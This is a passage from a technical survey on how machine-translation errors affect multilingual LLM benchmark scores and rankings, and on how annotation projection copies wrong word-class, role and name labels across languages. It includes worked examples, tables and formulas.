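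GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Azure's Spanish translation. Two experts found translation faults in 59 of them. In a question about an English landscape painter, for example, Azure translated the right answer, John Constable, as "Juan Alguacil" ("alguacil" is Spanish for "constable"). The other painters kept their English names, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. After the experts corrected the faults, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 questions correctly, which adds 2.8 points to its score on the whole set.

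ChatGPT's translations lowered the score less. Of the 57 questions that GPT-4 answered correctly only in English, 25 had translation faults. Correcting these faults let GPT-4 answer either 14 or 16 more questions correctly (the published figures conflict), which added just over 1 point to its score. One question that GPT-4 got wrong in both translations was about the "American multiplication table", an old expression for the rapid growth of the US population. Plaza and colleagues concluded that the expression has no Spanish equivalent, so rewording the translation could not fix the question.

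Some of these recoveries were probably luck. GPT-4 also got 21 questions right in Azure's Spanish that it had got wrong in English, so its answers changed in both directions. Ten of the 69 failed questions had sound translations, and asking those ten again would have given a rough idea of how many wrong answers become correct by chance.

Professional translations can also contain errors that lower scores. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. One German translation omitted the "not" from "How many girls are not in the girl scout?" Another translated "every second glass" as "jedes weitere Glas" (each additional glass), which changes the price of the order.

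When most of the strong models failed a translated problem, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. They also rewrote the program that extracts the final number from a model's answer. The old program was written for English formatting, so it read the French number "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and could not read Bengali numerals. The table separates the effects of the two repairs.

| Problems | Answer-reading program | GPT-5 in French | Gemma 3 27B in Bengali |
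|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 80.0% | 45.2% |
| original | improved | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| repaired | original | 88.0% | 44.0% |
| repaired | improved | 98.4% | 91.2% |

The answer-reading program caused most of Gemma's loss in Bengali arithmetic, and better translations did not help until the team had fixed the program. The first row alone therefore makes Gemma look much worse at the task than it is.

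With the improved program, repairing the problems raised the eleven models' average scores in the ten languages by 5.3 to 6.8 points. Peter and colleagues also clarified 22 of the English problems, which raised English scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points, so not all of the gain in the ten languages comes from better translation. Subtracting each model's English gain leaves about 2.5 to 5.4 points.

This figure probably overstates how much the errors lowered scores. The team looked for problems that strong models failed, then kept retranslating or rewording them until models could solve them, which partly guaranteed high scores on the repaired problems. But Gemma 3 12B, which is unlikely to have been among the strong models, also gained 5.3 points, so the repairs must have corrected real faults too.

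### Do the rankings hold?

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors mostly lower all models' scores by a similar amount and rarely change the ranking. When they predicted what the eight models would score without translation errors, the average rank correlation between the predicted and observed rankings was above 0.999, where 1 means an identical order.

The regression could hardly have found a change in rankings, because its only error effect, *b*₁, is the same for every model. Suppose that 63% of the items contain errors, and that errors lower model X's score on those items by 2 points and model Y's by 12. If X scores 70% overall and Y scores 68%, then without the errors X would score about 71% and Y about 76%, putting Y ahead. Correcting for a shared effect of about 7 points would instead add 4 to 5 points to both scores and leave X ahead.

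The models' predicted gains differ slightly, because the same increase in odds adds more points near 50% than near 100%. For any one set of labels in the appendix, the gains differ by at most 1 point between models, so two models would have to be closer than that to swap ranks. Adding a separate error effect for each model would test whether the rankings hold.

The repaired MGSM problems are a better test because each model answered them separately. With the improved answer-reading program, the ranking by average score changed only among models that had been within about half a point of each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, moved from third to first, passing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it had started only 0.3 points behind GPT-5. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result on the RECON test, where the differences between scores on the machine translation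 and on a human-corrected version were consistent across seven models.

Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception in a Finnish study, *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets*. They compared a DeepL translation of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, with a new human translation of its 1,172 questions. The translation company's first delivery was so poor that they had the whole human translation revised.

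The team tested seven models trained for Finnish on both versions. For each question, the evaluation software calculated the probability the model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. Longer options tend to be less probable because they contain more text, so the team also calculated a "normalised" accuracy that corrects for length.

| Model | Normalised: human → machine | Plain: human → machine |
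|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 41.4% → 36.9% | 36.1% → 34.1% |
| Poro 34B Chat | 39.7% → 39.1% | 37.6% → 37.4% |
| Viking 13B | 38.7% → 32.9% | 34.6% → 31.2% |
| Viking 7B | 36.3% → 32.6% | 30.8% → 30.1% |
| Ahma 7B | 35.8% → 32.7% | 30.2% → 27.6% |
| Ahma 3B | 32.4% → 30.7% | 27.8% → 27.0% |
| Ahma 3B Instruct | 32.3% → 31.0% | 29.0% → 25.9% |

Every model scored lower on the machine translation, by an average of 3.0 points on the normalised measure and 1.8 on the plain one. Larger models stayed ahead of smaller ones, except that Viking 7B and Ahma 7B were almost level. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues therefore consider machine translation good enough for comparing Finnish models on short multiple-choice questions.

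They were surprised, however, that the two base models (Poro 34B and Ahma 3B) beat their chat versions on the human translation but lost to them on the machine translation. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the two Ahma 3B models are only 0.1 points apart on the human translation, or about one question. On plain accuracy, Poro's chat version also leads on both translations, while Ahma's chat version leads on the human translation and trails on the machine translation.

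On both measures, though, Poro's base version loses more from machine translation than its chat version does. The researchers suggest that training on instructions may make a model's language more like machine translation. This is plausible for Poro because its developers trained the chat version on English instructions that the base model had translated into Finnish.

Machine translation sometimes made questions easier. In a question about chameleons, the human translator translated "hunt for food" as "saalistaa", the verb for predators, while DeepL used "metsästää", which describes human hunting but is probably more common. Poro's chat version chose the right answer only with DeepL's less accurate verb. The average loss of 3 points is therefore net of some gains from poor translation.

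### Human and machine translations in many languages

Choenni and colleagues translated four tests into 198 languages with the translation system NLLB, and their results show more clearly that errors can affect models differently. Where human translations already existed, they compared scores on the human and machine versions. The average difference was 2.6 points, and they judged machine translation "a valid alternative" to human translation, but their results for individual models and languages support a more limited claim.

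On XStoryCloze, where a model chooses between two endings to a short story, the same machine translations lowered one model's accuracy far more than the others'. The table shows accuracy on the human translation and then on the machine translation.

| Languages | XLM-R | BLOOMz | AYA-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 80.2% → 80.1% | 78.9% → 77.8% | 92.1% → 87.4% |
| Basque | 79% → 79% | 84% → 78% | 83% → 75% |
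| Russian | 84% → 85% | 73% → 73% | 90% → 82% |

In Basque, BLOOMz ranks first and XLM-R last on the human translation, but XLM-R ranks first and AYA last on the machine translation. In Russian, AYA falls from first to second. The models are not quite comparable, since XLM-R was trained on English examples of the task while the other two were prompted. Still, if machine translation lowered every model's score by the same amount, the rankings would not change.

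AYA may have lost more because it understood the stories better to begin with. If a model already misreads a story, a mistranslation can do little further harm. The regression on EU20 showed the same pattern across questions, with larger drops on those that a model could solve in English.

On XCOPA, in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, XLM-R's average over eleven languages was almost identical on the human and machine translations (66.3% and 66.5%), but its scores for single languages differed by almost 5 points on average. With machine translation, its accuracy rose from 49% to 59% in Quechua and fell from 66% to 58% in Swahili. Guessing would score 50%, so XLM-R appears to have no ability at the task in Quechua when tested on the human translation, but some when tested on the machine translation.

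Choenni and colleagues also report high correlations, mostly above 0.8, between scores on human-translated and machine-translated tests. Each correlation compares one model's scores across languages, so it shows whether the order of that model's easier and harder languages stays the same, but not whether the ranking of models does. They limit their recommendation to classification tasks like these four because they had more trouble translating question-answering tests.

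Newer machine translations can make a test easier than human translations do. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models scored on average 4.1 points lower on human translations than in English, and 5.3 points lower on machine translations supplied by the tests' makers. The models scored only 0.6 points lower on translations the researchers made with a language model.

Those averages cover different tests and languages, so the researchers also gave all 25 models the same XNLI and Belebele questions in English, in the human translation and in their own translation, made by a language model. They conclude that the translation itself accounts for part of the loss, probably because a language model stays closer to the English wording than a person does. XNLI's human translators also translated the two sentences of each pair separately, which removed words the sentences shared.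 At least on that test, the smaller loss could also mean that the new translation is better.

A machine translation may contain errors and still produce the same score as a human translation, if its closeness to English makes up for them. Two translations that produce the same score may also give a different result from a test originally written in the language. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examines this possibility with 29 models.

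### How the choice of languages raises an average

Averages over many languages have another source of error, which usually works in the opposite direction. Choenni and colleagues called a language low-resource for a model if it made up more than 0% but less than 0.1% of the model's training text. They compared each model's average in the few low-resource languages that the original tests covered with its average in all the low-resource languages they had added. Both averages use machine translations.

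| Test | XLM-R | BLOOMz | AYA-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 74.4% → 71.9% | 70.9% → 68.3% | 73.5% → 75.5% |
| XCOPA | 66.4% → 61.7% | 63.0% → 54.3% | 82.8% → 79.8% |
| XStoryCloze | 74.1% → 69.9% | 79.4% → 64.5% | 85.5% → 86.4% |

For XLM-R and BLOOMz, the original selection of languages gives an average that is 2.5 to 15 points too high. Test makers need translators and some interest in the language, so the low-resource languages they choose probably have more text and better tools than most others in that group. But AYA's average rises slightly on two of the three tests when the other languages are added, so the effect is not general, even though the researchers describe it as a tendency across all the tests.

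Translation quality could explain some of the drop. NLLB translates less well into languages with little text, so scores in the added languages may be lower partly because the questions contain more errors. Choenni and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between translation quality and scores, which counts against this explanation. But they measured quality on 100 general sentences per language, not on the test questions.

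An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that, with perfect translations, a model would average 70% on the low-resource languages in a test and 62% across all low-resource languages. If translation errors lower its score on the test by 4 points, the reported average is 66%, which understates its score on the tested languages by 4 points and overstates its score across all low-resource languages by the same amount. Correcting the translations would raise the reported average to 70%, which is accurate for the tested languages but 8 points too high for all low-resource languages.

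## How does annotation projection put wrong labels on words?

Annotation projection mislabels a word when a program copies the label from the wrong English word, or when it copies from the right word but the label does not suit the other language. Better alignment programs can prevent many errors of the first kind, but they cannot make English labels fit French or Chinese grammar. Both kinds of error can occur even in a perfectly translated sentence.

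### Copying word classes

For word classes, the labels to be copied usually come from an automatic tagger, which marks each English word as a noun, a verb and so on. If *A* is the set of alignment links and the translated word *t* has exactly one link, the rule is

tag(*t*) = tag(*s*), where (*s*, *t*) is the link in *A*.

Suppose a corpus pairs "Laws protect workers" with "Les lois protègent les travailleurs". The French sentence needs an article before each noun and the English sentence has none, so the alignment program may link "laws" to both "les" and "lois".

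| French word | Linked English word | Copied tag | Correct tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Les | laws | noun | article |
| lois | laws | noun | noun |
| protègent | protect | verb | verb |
| les | workers | noun | article |
| travailleurs | workers | noun | noun |

Only three of the five copied tags are right (60%), although the English tags and the translation are correct and the links are defensible.

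Fang and Cohn (2016), in *Learning when to trust distant supervision*, keep only one-to-one links, citing "laws" and "les lois" as the reason. This avoids wrong tags but also loses correct ones. In the example, "laws" and "workers" have two links each, so a strict filter would leave only "protègent" with a tag. Fang and Cohn then give each word without a usable link a mixture of the tags in the English sentence, in proportion to their frequency. For "les", the mixture would be two-thirds noun and one-third verb. The right tag would be missing because the English sentence has no article.

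A translated word can also be linked to several English words. Onyenwe, Onyedinma and colleagues (2019), in *Bootstrapping Method for Developing Part-of-Speech Tagged Corpus in Low Resource Languages Tagset*, projected tags from an English New Testament onto an Igbo one and found that about 25,000 of the 264,000 Igbo words had multiple links. They gave each of these words the most common tag among its links. In a verse where Isaac "became father to" Jacob, the Igbo verb "amụọ" was linked to "father" twice and "became" once, so it was wrongly tagged as a noun.

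To break ties, they chose the tag *t* with the highest value of

P(*w* | *t*) = (times the word *w* has tag *t*) / (times any word has tag *t*).

This formula favours rare tags. Suppose a word receives the noun tag 40 times and the preposition tag 20 times, in a corpus with 40,000 noun tags and 10,000 preposition tags. Dividing by these totals gives 0.001 for noun and 0.002 for preposition, so the word is labelled a preposition even though its links pointed to nouns twice as often. Dividing by the number of times the word occurs would avoid this.

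### Labels that cover several words

Names and semantic roles can cover several words. A semantic role is the part that a phrase plays in an event, such as the person who makes a promise or the thing promised. Padó and Lapata (2009), in *Cross-lingual Annotation Projection of Semantic Roles*, define the projected span of a role *r* as every translated word with a link to an English word in that role:

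span(*r*) = {*t* : (*s*, *t*) is in *A* for some English word *s* with label *r*}.

Missing alignment links leave holes in the projected span. In one study, filling in every word between the span's first and last word raised F1 from 40.8 to 48.9 on English–German development data. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) still uses a rule of this type, taking the smallest continuous span that contains all the linked words.

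Filling gaps does not help when the missing word is at the edge of the span. Padó and Lapata's example pairs "Kim promised to be on time" with "Kim versprach, pünktlich zu kommen" (literally "Kim promised punctually to come"). The alignment program links "time" to "pünktlich" and "to" to "zu" but leaves "kommen" unlinked. The label for the thing promised therefore covers only "pünktlich zu".

A single wrong link can make a span far too long. Suppose the German translation of "Anna Klein met Peter Klein" is "Anna Klein traf Peter Klein", and the program links both English "Kleins" to the last German word. Anna's name is then linked to the first and last German words. Her label splits into two pieces unless the program fills the gap, in which case it covers the whole sentence and collides with Peter's. Politov, Shkalikov and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Projection-based Data Transfer*,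 list split labels, colliding labels and labels placed on the wrong words among the standard problems of projecting names.

### Dependency trees

The rule for trees uses two links at a time. If the English word *h* is the head of *d*, and the program links *h* to *h*′ and *d* to *d*′, then *h*′ becomes the head of *d*′. This works only if both sentences have the same structure, a premise researchers call the direct correspondence assumption.

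In *Measuring Divergence in Dependency Trees to Improve Projection Algorithms*, Georgi, Xia and Lewis (2016) test the assumption by counting how many head–dependent pairs in one tree have a counterpart in the other. The French tree in the example has four such pairs. "Lois" and "travailleurs" depend on "protègent", just as "laws" and "workers" depend on "protect". But each "les" depends on its noun, and English has no matching pair, so the match is 50%. If the program keeps the double links, the first "les" becomes a second subject of "protègent".

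Georgi and colleagues describe three common reasons for a mismatch: a word has no counterpart, two words share one counterpart, or a head and its dependent swap roles. The roles swap between "He likes swimming" and German "Er schwimmt gern" (literally "he swims gladly"). "Likes" is the head of the English sentence, but its counterpart "gern" depends on the German verb "schwimmt". Projection through correct word links would therefore make the adverb "gern" the head of the German sentence.

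### Which step causes the errors?

Padó and Lapata's experiment separates the effect of wrong links from that of wrong English labels. Two annotators labelled roles in 1,000 English-German sentence pairs from the European Parliament's proceedings, and neither saw both halves of a pair. Padó and Lapata then projected the English roles onto the German sentences and compared them with the German annotations. A projected label counted as correct only if both the role and the exact span matched.

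They also tried matching whole phrases, which can repair some missing links. The overlap between two phrases is

overlap = (linked words inside the phrase) / (all words that are linked, inside the phrase, or both).

"To be on time" is linked to two German words, both in the three-word phrase "pünktlich zu kommen", so the overlap is 2/3. In the other direction, the German phrase is linked to two of the four English words, so the overlap is 2/4. The average is 0.58, compared with 0.38 for "pünktlich" alone. The label therefore goes to the full phrase, even though "kommen" has no link.

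The table shows F1 on the test half of the data.

| English labels | Word links | Word by word | Whole phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | human | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| human | automatic | 50.0 | 80.5 |
| automatic | automatic | 41.6 | 54.9 |

Automatic links lowered the word-by-word method's score by 25 points but the phrase method's by only 3. Automatic English labels then lowered the phrase method's score by another 26 points, though part of that drop comes from automatic parses, which the last row uses instead of hand-corrected ones. The English role labeller had an F1 of only 68.1. With a stricter version of phrase matching, F1 was 79.2 on sentences where the labeller made no mistakes, 47.6 where it made one and 25.4 where it made more than one.

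Even with human labels and human links, the word-by-word method scored 75.0. Translators caused some of the remaining errors by adding words. One turned "Commissioner Barnier's clarification" into "die näheren Erläuterungen von Kommissar Barnier", where "die näheren" means "the more detailed". Those two words have no English counterpart, so the projected label misses the start of the phrase. Loose translation can also change a word's class, which is why Fang and Cohn found the Malagasy noun "fanomezan-kevitra" tagged as a verb.

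A translator can avoid some of these problems by staying closer to the original. *Just Use XML* (Thennal D K, Biemann and Hatzel, 2026) gives a Japanese example in which the natural translation drops a labelled pronoun, while a less natural but valid one keeps it. For a labelled "he", one French translation uses both "lui" and "il", so it is unclear which should get the label. A more direct translation avoids this ambiguity.

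French grammar requires the articles in "Les lois protègent les travailleurs", so no translator can avoid them. Padó and Lapata found a similar problem with the German word "daran" in "X glaubt daran, dass Y" (X believes that Y). "Daran" belongs to the role of the thing believed, but English has no matching word to copy the label from. Such errors remain even when the tagging, translation and alignment are all correct.

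### Borrowed and untranslated words

A borrowed word is often easy to align because its spelling is similar in both languages, but its English label may still be wrong in the other language. For example, English "We went camping" could become French "Nous avons fait du camping". An English tagger would normally label "camping" as a verb form, so projection would put a verb tag on the French word, which is a noun with an article.

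Projection may also mislabel words that the translator leaves in English. If "bi-flagellate autotroph" stays in an Icelandic sentence, projection labels the words as an adjective and a noun, but guidelines for Icelandic might call for a foreign-word tag, since neither word follows Icelandic grammar. Conversely, English taggers often use a foreign-word tag for phrases such as "coup d'état", and projection would then mark "coup d'État" as foreign in a French sentence.

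Proper-noun tags cause the same kind of conflict. English writers capitalise "Brexit" and taggers treat it as a proper noun, but many Spanish writers use "brexit" as a common noun, in lowercase. The copied tag is more reliable for personal names. In Onyenwe and colleagues' Igbo text, the proper-noun tag copied from English agrees with the Igbo annotation for the respelled names "Matiu", "Jisos" and "Kraist".

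Names are harder to label when the target language attaches grammatical markers to them. *T-Projection* (García-Ferrero, Agerri and Rigau, 2023) gives a Shona translation containing "weGermany" (of Germany) and "yeEuropean Union" (of the European Union), which combine Shona prefixes with untranslated English names. Its method labels the whole word "weGermany". An earlier method, EasyProject, translates the sentence with brackets around the names and produces "we [Germany]", separating a prefix that Shona writes as part of the word. The English labels don't show whether the prefix belongs to the name, because English has no such prefixes.

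Projection can also mislabel words when the two languages use different sets of tags, as English and Igbo do. The word "kọrọ" received a noun tag from "history", but the Igbo annotation treats it as a verb with a particular suffix, a category that English tags lack. Onyenwe and colleagues used a small hand-tagged sample to learn rules for converting the tags, which raised agreement with the Igbo annotation from 6% to 84%. The starting figure is low mainly because many tags have different names in the two systems, such as "NN" and "NNC" for a common noun, so it does not mean that 94% of the words had the wrong class. None of these studies reports errors on borrowed words separately, so it is unclear how common those errors are.

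### How accurate are the copied labels?

Yarowsky and Ngai (2001) made the best-known measurement of projected word classes by copying English tags onto French text. Padó and Lapata report that even after people had corrected the links between English and French words by hand, between 69% and 78% of the tags were right, depending on how fine-grained the tags were. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from the English tagger, the translation or differences between the languages.

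Direct projection of dependency trees did much worse. In work from the mid-2000s, Hwa and colleagues found that only about 37–38% of the relations carried over from English to Spanish or Chinese. Padó and Lapata give the slightly higher figure for Spanish, while Georgi and colleagues give it for Chinese, so one account has swapped the languages. According to Georgi and colleagues, hand-written correction rules raised accuracy to 70.3% for Spanish and 67.3% for Chinese. Many of the errors were therefore regular enough for simple rules to correct, though writing the rules required knowledge of each language.

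Fang and Cohn used the same regularity without writing rules. They trained a tagger on 1,000 hand-tagged words and a large projected corpus, and it learned how likely each true tag was to appear as each projected tag. Its average accuracy in eight European languages was 91.7%, compared with 88.1% for a similar tagger trained only on the hand-tagged words and 78.0% for one trained only on projected tags. A tagger trained on both without learning the projection errors averaged 87.2%.

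Semantic roles should carry over better than grammar, because a translation usually keeps who did what to whom. Padó and Lapata cite Fung and colleagues, who found 75–95% agreement between English and Chinese, depending on the role, in an automatically labelled corpus. In Padó and Lapata's own English–German data, the two languages described the same type of event in 72% of the sentence pairs, and the roles matched with an F1 of 91.4.

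Padó and Lapata treat this divergence as setting an upper limit on the accuracy of projection. If the German sentence describes a different type of event, projection will copy the wrong label even when the words are linked perfectly. The 72% figure understates how well the languages correspond, because annotators labelling the same sentence in the same language agreed on the event type only 88% of the time. However, the sample probably made projection look easier than it is, because the researchers selected sentence pairs whose linked words shared at least one event type and excluded pairs where the English word's meaning was missing from their database.

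Tripodi and Liu (2025), in *Predicate-Argument Structure Divergences in Chinese and English Parallel Sentences*, report much less agreement in 400 professionally translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents. Only 52 pairs (13%) had identical annotations for all their verbs. The Chinese sentences contained 1,198 verbs and the English sentences contained 909, partly because Chinese often uses a verb where English has a noun, as in "the elimination of nuclear weapons".

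| What happens to the verb | English verbs | Chinese verbs |
|---|---|---|
| same meaning label in the translation | 59.1% | 44.8% |
| translated by a verb with another label | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| translated by a noun or other word | 8.3% | 23.7% |
| no counterpart | 5.7% | 11.4% |

The 13% is compatible with the 59.1% because a sentence counts as identical only if all its verbs match. It is also compatible with the 75–95% agreement that Fung and colleagues found, since they compared broad roles and Tripodi and Liu compared detailed verb meanings. Some mismatches look like inconsistent annotation. For example, English "take" often has the label "take", while its Chinese counterpart "采取" has the label "carry out an action", although both mean the same thing in "take steps".

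Tripodi and Liu also projected the labels automatically with two modern alignment methods, which reached F1 scores of 29.6 and 38.0 from English to Chinese, and 44.7 and 46.8 from Chinese to English. Missing labels were the main problem. From English to Chinese, about 66% of the copied labels were right, but they covered only 19–27% of the labels that the Chinese sentences needed. If a verb has no counterpart in the other language, neither its label nor the labels of its roles can be copied.

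### Voting over several source languages

If a text exists in several languages, a program can project tags from all of them and let them vote. Plank, Klerke and Agić (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, use this formula for word classes:

votes(*l*, *t*) = sum over all linked source words *s* of *p*(*l* | *s*) × *a*(*s*, *t*).

Here *p*(*l* | *s*) is the source tagger's confidence in label *l*, and *a*(*s*, *t*) is the alignment program's confidence in the link. The translated word receives the label with the most votes.

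Suppose a Croatian word is linked to the English word "supports", which can be a noun or a verb, and to the Danish verb "støtter".

| Source word | Noun | Verb | Confidence in the link | Votes for noun | Votes for verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English "supports" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Danish "støtter" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Total | | | | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The Croatian word is tagged as a verb, although projecting from English alone would have tagged it as a noun. Voting works here because the Danish tagger does not repeat the English tagger's mistake. Voting would not help with "Les lois", because Danish, like English, uses no article in "Love beskytter arbejdere" (laws protect workers). Adding Spanish, which has "Las leyes", could supply the missing article tag.

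Plank and colleagues also calculate the share of words in each sentence that have a link, average it over 21 source languages, and keep the sentences with the highest averages. Taggers trained on these sentences were more accurate than those trained on a much larger random selection.

The same voting method failed for names in most of the settings that matter for small languages. In *Low-resource named entity recognition via multi-source projection*, Enghoff, Harrison and Agić (2018) projected the names of people, places and organisations in 17 languages, trained a tagger for each language on the projected labels, and tested it on hand-labelled text. With three source languages, the average F1 was 60.7 when the projected text came from the European Parliament, but 16.3 when it came from the religious publisher Watchtower. Choosing the best number of source languages for each target raised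 the Watchtower average only to 21.1.

The two averages cover slightly different languages, but the gap remains on the 13 languages in both collections (60.4 against 18.9). Religious texts contain few of the names that a news tagger needs. After selection, the parliamentary text had 65 times as many place names and 60 times as many organisations as the Watchtower text. It was also larger, with better sentence matching and word alignment, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure comes from wrong labels and how much from missing names. Watchtower text exists in over 300 languages, while the parliamentary text covers only 21, most of which have other resources. Enghoff and colleagues therefore advise against relying on projection alone to label names in truly low-resource languages.

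### Newer ways to place labels

Recent methods mostly try to find the right phrase directly and rely less on links between single words. They place labels for names, answers and medical terms much more accurately than earlier methods did. The experiments do not cover parts of speech or dependency trees, so they do not show whether grammatical labels improve as well.

T-Projection, the method that García-Ferrero and colleagues introduced, first has a language model propose up to 100 phrases in the translated sentence. A translation system then scores how well each candidate *B* translates the labelled English phrase *A*:

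sim(*A* | *B*) = *p*(*A* | *B*) / *p*(*A* | *A*).

The numerator is the probability of translating *B* as *A*, adjusted for length. The final score is the average of both directions. In the sentence "Me encanta Nueva York", the candidate "Nueva York" scores 0.98 as a match for "New York", "York" scores 0.82 and "encanta" (loves) scores 0.22.

Averaged over three tasks, T-Projection reached an F1 of 93.9, compared with 85.3 for the best alignment program. It would have reached 98.0 if it had always picked the best of its candidates, so most of its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong one. In two of the tasks, however, the reference labels were English labels that people had carried over by hand. A score of 95 there means that the method closely matched how people carry labels over, but annotators who knew only the Spanish text might have chosen different labels.

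Politov and colleagues kept word links but used them to score each pair of an English name and a candidate phrase. The score is the number of linked words divided by the pair's combined length in words, and the chosen phrases cannot overlap. In the example with Anna and Peter Klein, "Peter Klein" has two linked words and scores 2/4, so the program assigns it first. That leaves "Anna Klein", with a score of 1/4, for Anna. This works if a name tagger has proposed only the two full names. If every sequence of words is a candidate, "Anna" alone scores 1/3 and is chosen instead.

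They tested complete pipelines in 57 languages, translating each sentence into English, labelling the names there and projecting the labels back. On 39 languages from the XTREME collection, the best version of the new method averaged an F1 of 46.4, compared with 41.8 for the older alignment rules and 50.9 for a multilingual model trained on English and applied directly. Projection was more useful in 18 African languages, where the older rules did best with 67.3 and the direct model reached only 52.1.

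Another approach is to put tags into the English text before translating it, so that they carry over into the translation with the words. Thennal D K and colleagues trained the translation system NLLB to do this with markup such as `<a>` and `</a>`. On XQuAD and MLQA, their method, LabelPigeon, had F1 scores of 79.2 and 79.9 for matching the reference answers, compared with 50.6 and 52.8 for word alignment. Answers counted as matches if their spelling was only 50% similar, so these scores are not comparable with those of T-Projection. In a manual check of 137 labels in German, 118 (86%) were correct.

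The system kept 92.5% of labels in the translation when each sentence had one label, but only 69.3% when sentences had many nested labels. Thennal D K and colleagues accept that translating around labels can make the wording less natural, but argue that this does little harm in training data. The argument is weaker for test data, because unnatural wording there can change the score.

In *Cross-Lingual Clinical Annotation Projection as Constrained Text Generation*, Rey-Blanes, Moreno-Barea and Veredas (2026) give a language model the labelled Spanish document and the finished translation, and instruct it to insert tags into the translation without altering any of its characters. A program then removes the tags and checks that the text is unchanged and that the number of labels matches the Spanish original.

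The documents describe medical cases and have labels for diseases, symptoms and procedures. They were translated into English, Czech, Italian, Dutch, Romanian and Swedish. The model GLM 5.2 reached an average F1 of 92.0 for exact spans, compared with 83.5 for the best earlier system. Its score rose to 97.2 when partly overlapping spans earned partial credit, which means that many of the remaining errors were labels that marked the right phrase but included a word too many or too few. Dutch was the hardest language, with exact-span scores between 82.7 and 89.4.

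Language models also make mistakes that alignment programs do not, such as rewriting the text, leaving out a label or adding one twice. The automatic check catches many of these, but it does not detect tags placed on the wrong disease. Requiring the original and the translation to have the same number of labels could also cause errors when a translator has merged two symptoms into one expression. The method is also slow. Gemma 4, which hospitals can run on their own computers, took 27 seconds per document, while a trained alignment system took about a tenth of a second.

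## What do tagging and parsing scores on such corpora measure?

A tagging or parsing score measures how often a system agrees with the labels in the test set. If people made those labels for text written in the language, the score comes close to measuring how often the system is right. If a program copied the labels from another language, a system also gains points by repeating the program's mistakes, so a less accurate tagger can score higher than a more accurate one.

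### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the words in a test have wrong labels. Let *a* be a tagger's accuracy on the correctly labelled words, and *r* the share of the wrong labels that it reproduces. Then

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + *re*.

The tagger's true accuracy depends on *u*, the share of the mislabelled words that it tags correctly:

true accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + *ue*.

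No tagger can give a word both the right tag and the wrong one, so *u* is at most 1 − *r*.

The table compares two taggers on a test in which 10% of the labels are wrong. Tagger A learned from hand-labelled text, and tagger B from text with labels projected the same way as the test labels.

| | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled words (*a*) | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong labels reproduced (*r*) | 1% | 70% |
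| Points from correctly labelled words | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| Points from wrong labels | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Observed accuracy | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Possible true accuracy | 85.5–95.4% | 81.0–84.0% |

B scores 2.4 points higher than A, although A is the better tagger even in the case least favourable to it. If A tags the mislabelled words as accurately as the others, its true accuracy is 95%, over 9 points higher than its score.

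A tagger can reproduce many wrong labels because projection errors are often regular. If projection tags the French article "les" as a noun throughout the training text, the tagger learns to do the same, and a test set with the same error counts this as correct. Random errors distort a ranking less because no tagger can learn them, so they lower the scores of all good taggers by similar amounts.

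In *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers* (1998), Padró and Màrquez analysed how wrong labels in a test corpus affect measured accuracy, using English taggers and hand-tagged newspaper text. They wrote *r*, the probability that a tagger matches a wrong label, as (1 − *u*)*p*. Here *u* is the probability that the tagger is right when the corpus is wrong, and *p* is the probability that it makes the same mistake as the corpus when both are wrong. Errors that the training and test text share raise *p*. Since researchers rarely know *u* and *p*, Padró and Màrquez calculated a range for the true accuracy. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the observed accuracy is 93%, the true accuracy could be between 90% and 96%.

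Padró and Màrquez then compared two real taggers on the ambiguous words in a *Wall Street Journal* corpus with about 3% wrong tags. The taggers scored 91.35% and 92.82%. With *p* set to 1, the first tagger's true accuracy could lie between 90.75% and 93.99%, and the second's between 92.22% and 95.55%. Because these ranges overlap, they concluded that the second tagger might not be better than the first.

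That conclusion is very cautious. The lead of 1.47 points would disappear only if the second tagger copied about a quarter of the wrong tags where the first gives the right one. This seems unlikely for two taggers that learned from the same text, but much more likely if only one learned from projected labels. With 10% wrong labels, the same difference in behaviour would cancel a lead of 5 points.

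For projected word classes, 10% is an optimistic figure. In Yarowsky and Ngai's French experiment, at least 22% of the projected tags were wrong.

Hand-labelled tests contain errors too. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares CoNLL-2003, an English news corpus with labelled names, with a corrected version and finds different labels on 1.20% of the words and punctuation marks. *CleanCoNLL* (2023), which introduced the corrected version, reports that about 10% of the names in a sample of the original were wrong or missing. The second figure is higher because most words in a news text don't belong to a name, and because the sample contained only sentences whose labels differed between versions of the corpus.

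### Three ways to combine training and test data

Whether projection errors distort a score depends on where they are. Researchers use three main set-ups:

| Training labels | Test sentences | Test labels | Main effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| projected | native | made by people | errors learned in training lower it |
| projected | native or translated | projected | repeating the errors raises it, correcting them lowers it |
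| of any kind | translated | made by people | the wording of the translation can raise or lower it |

### Projected parsers on native text

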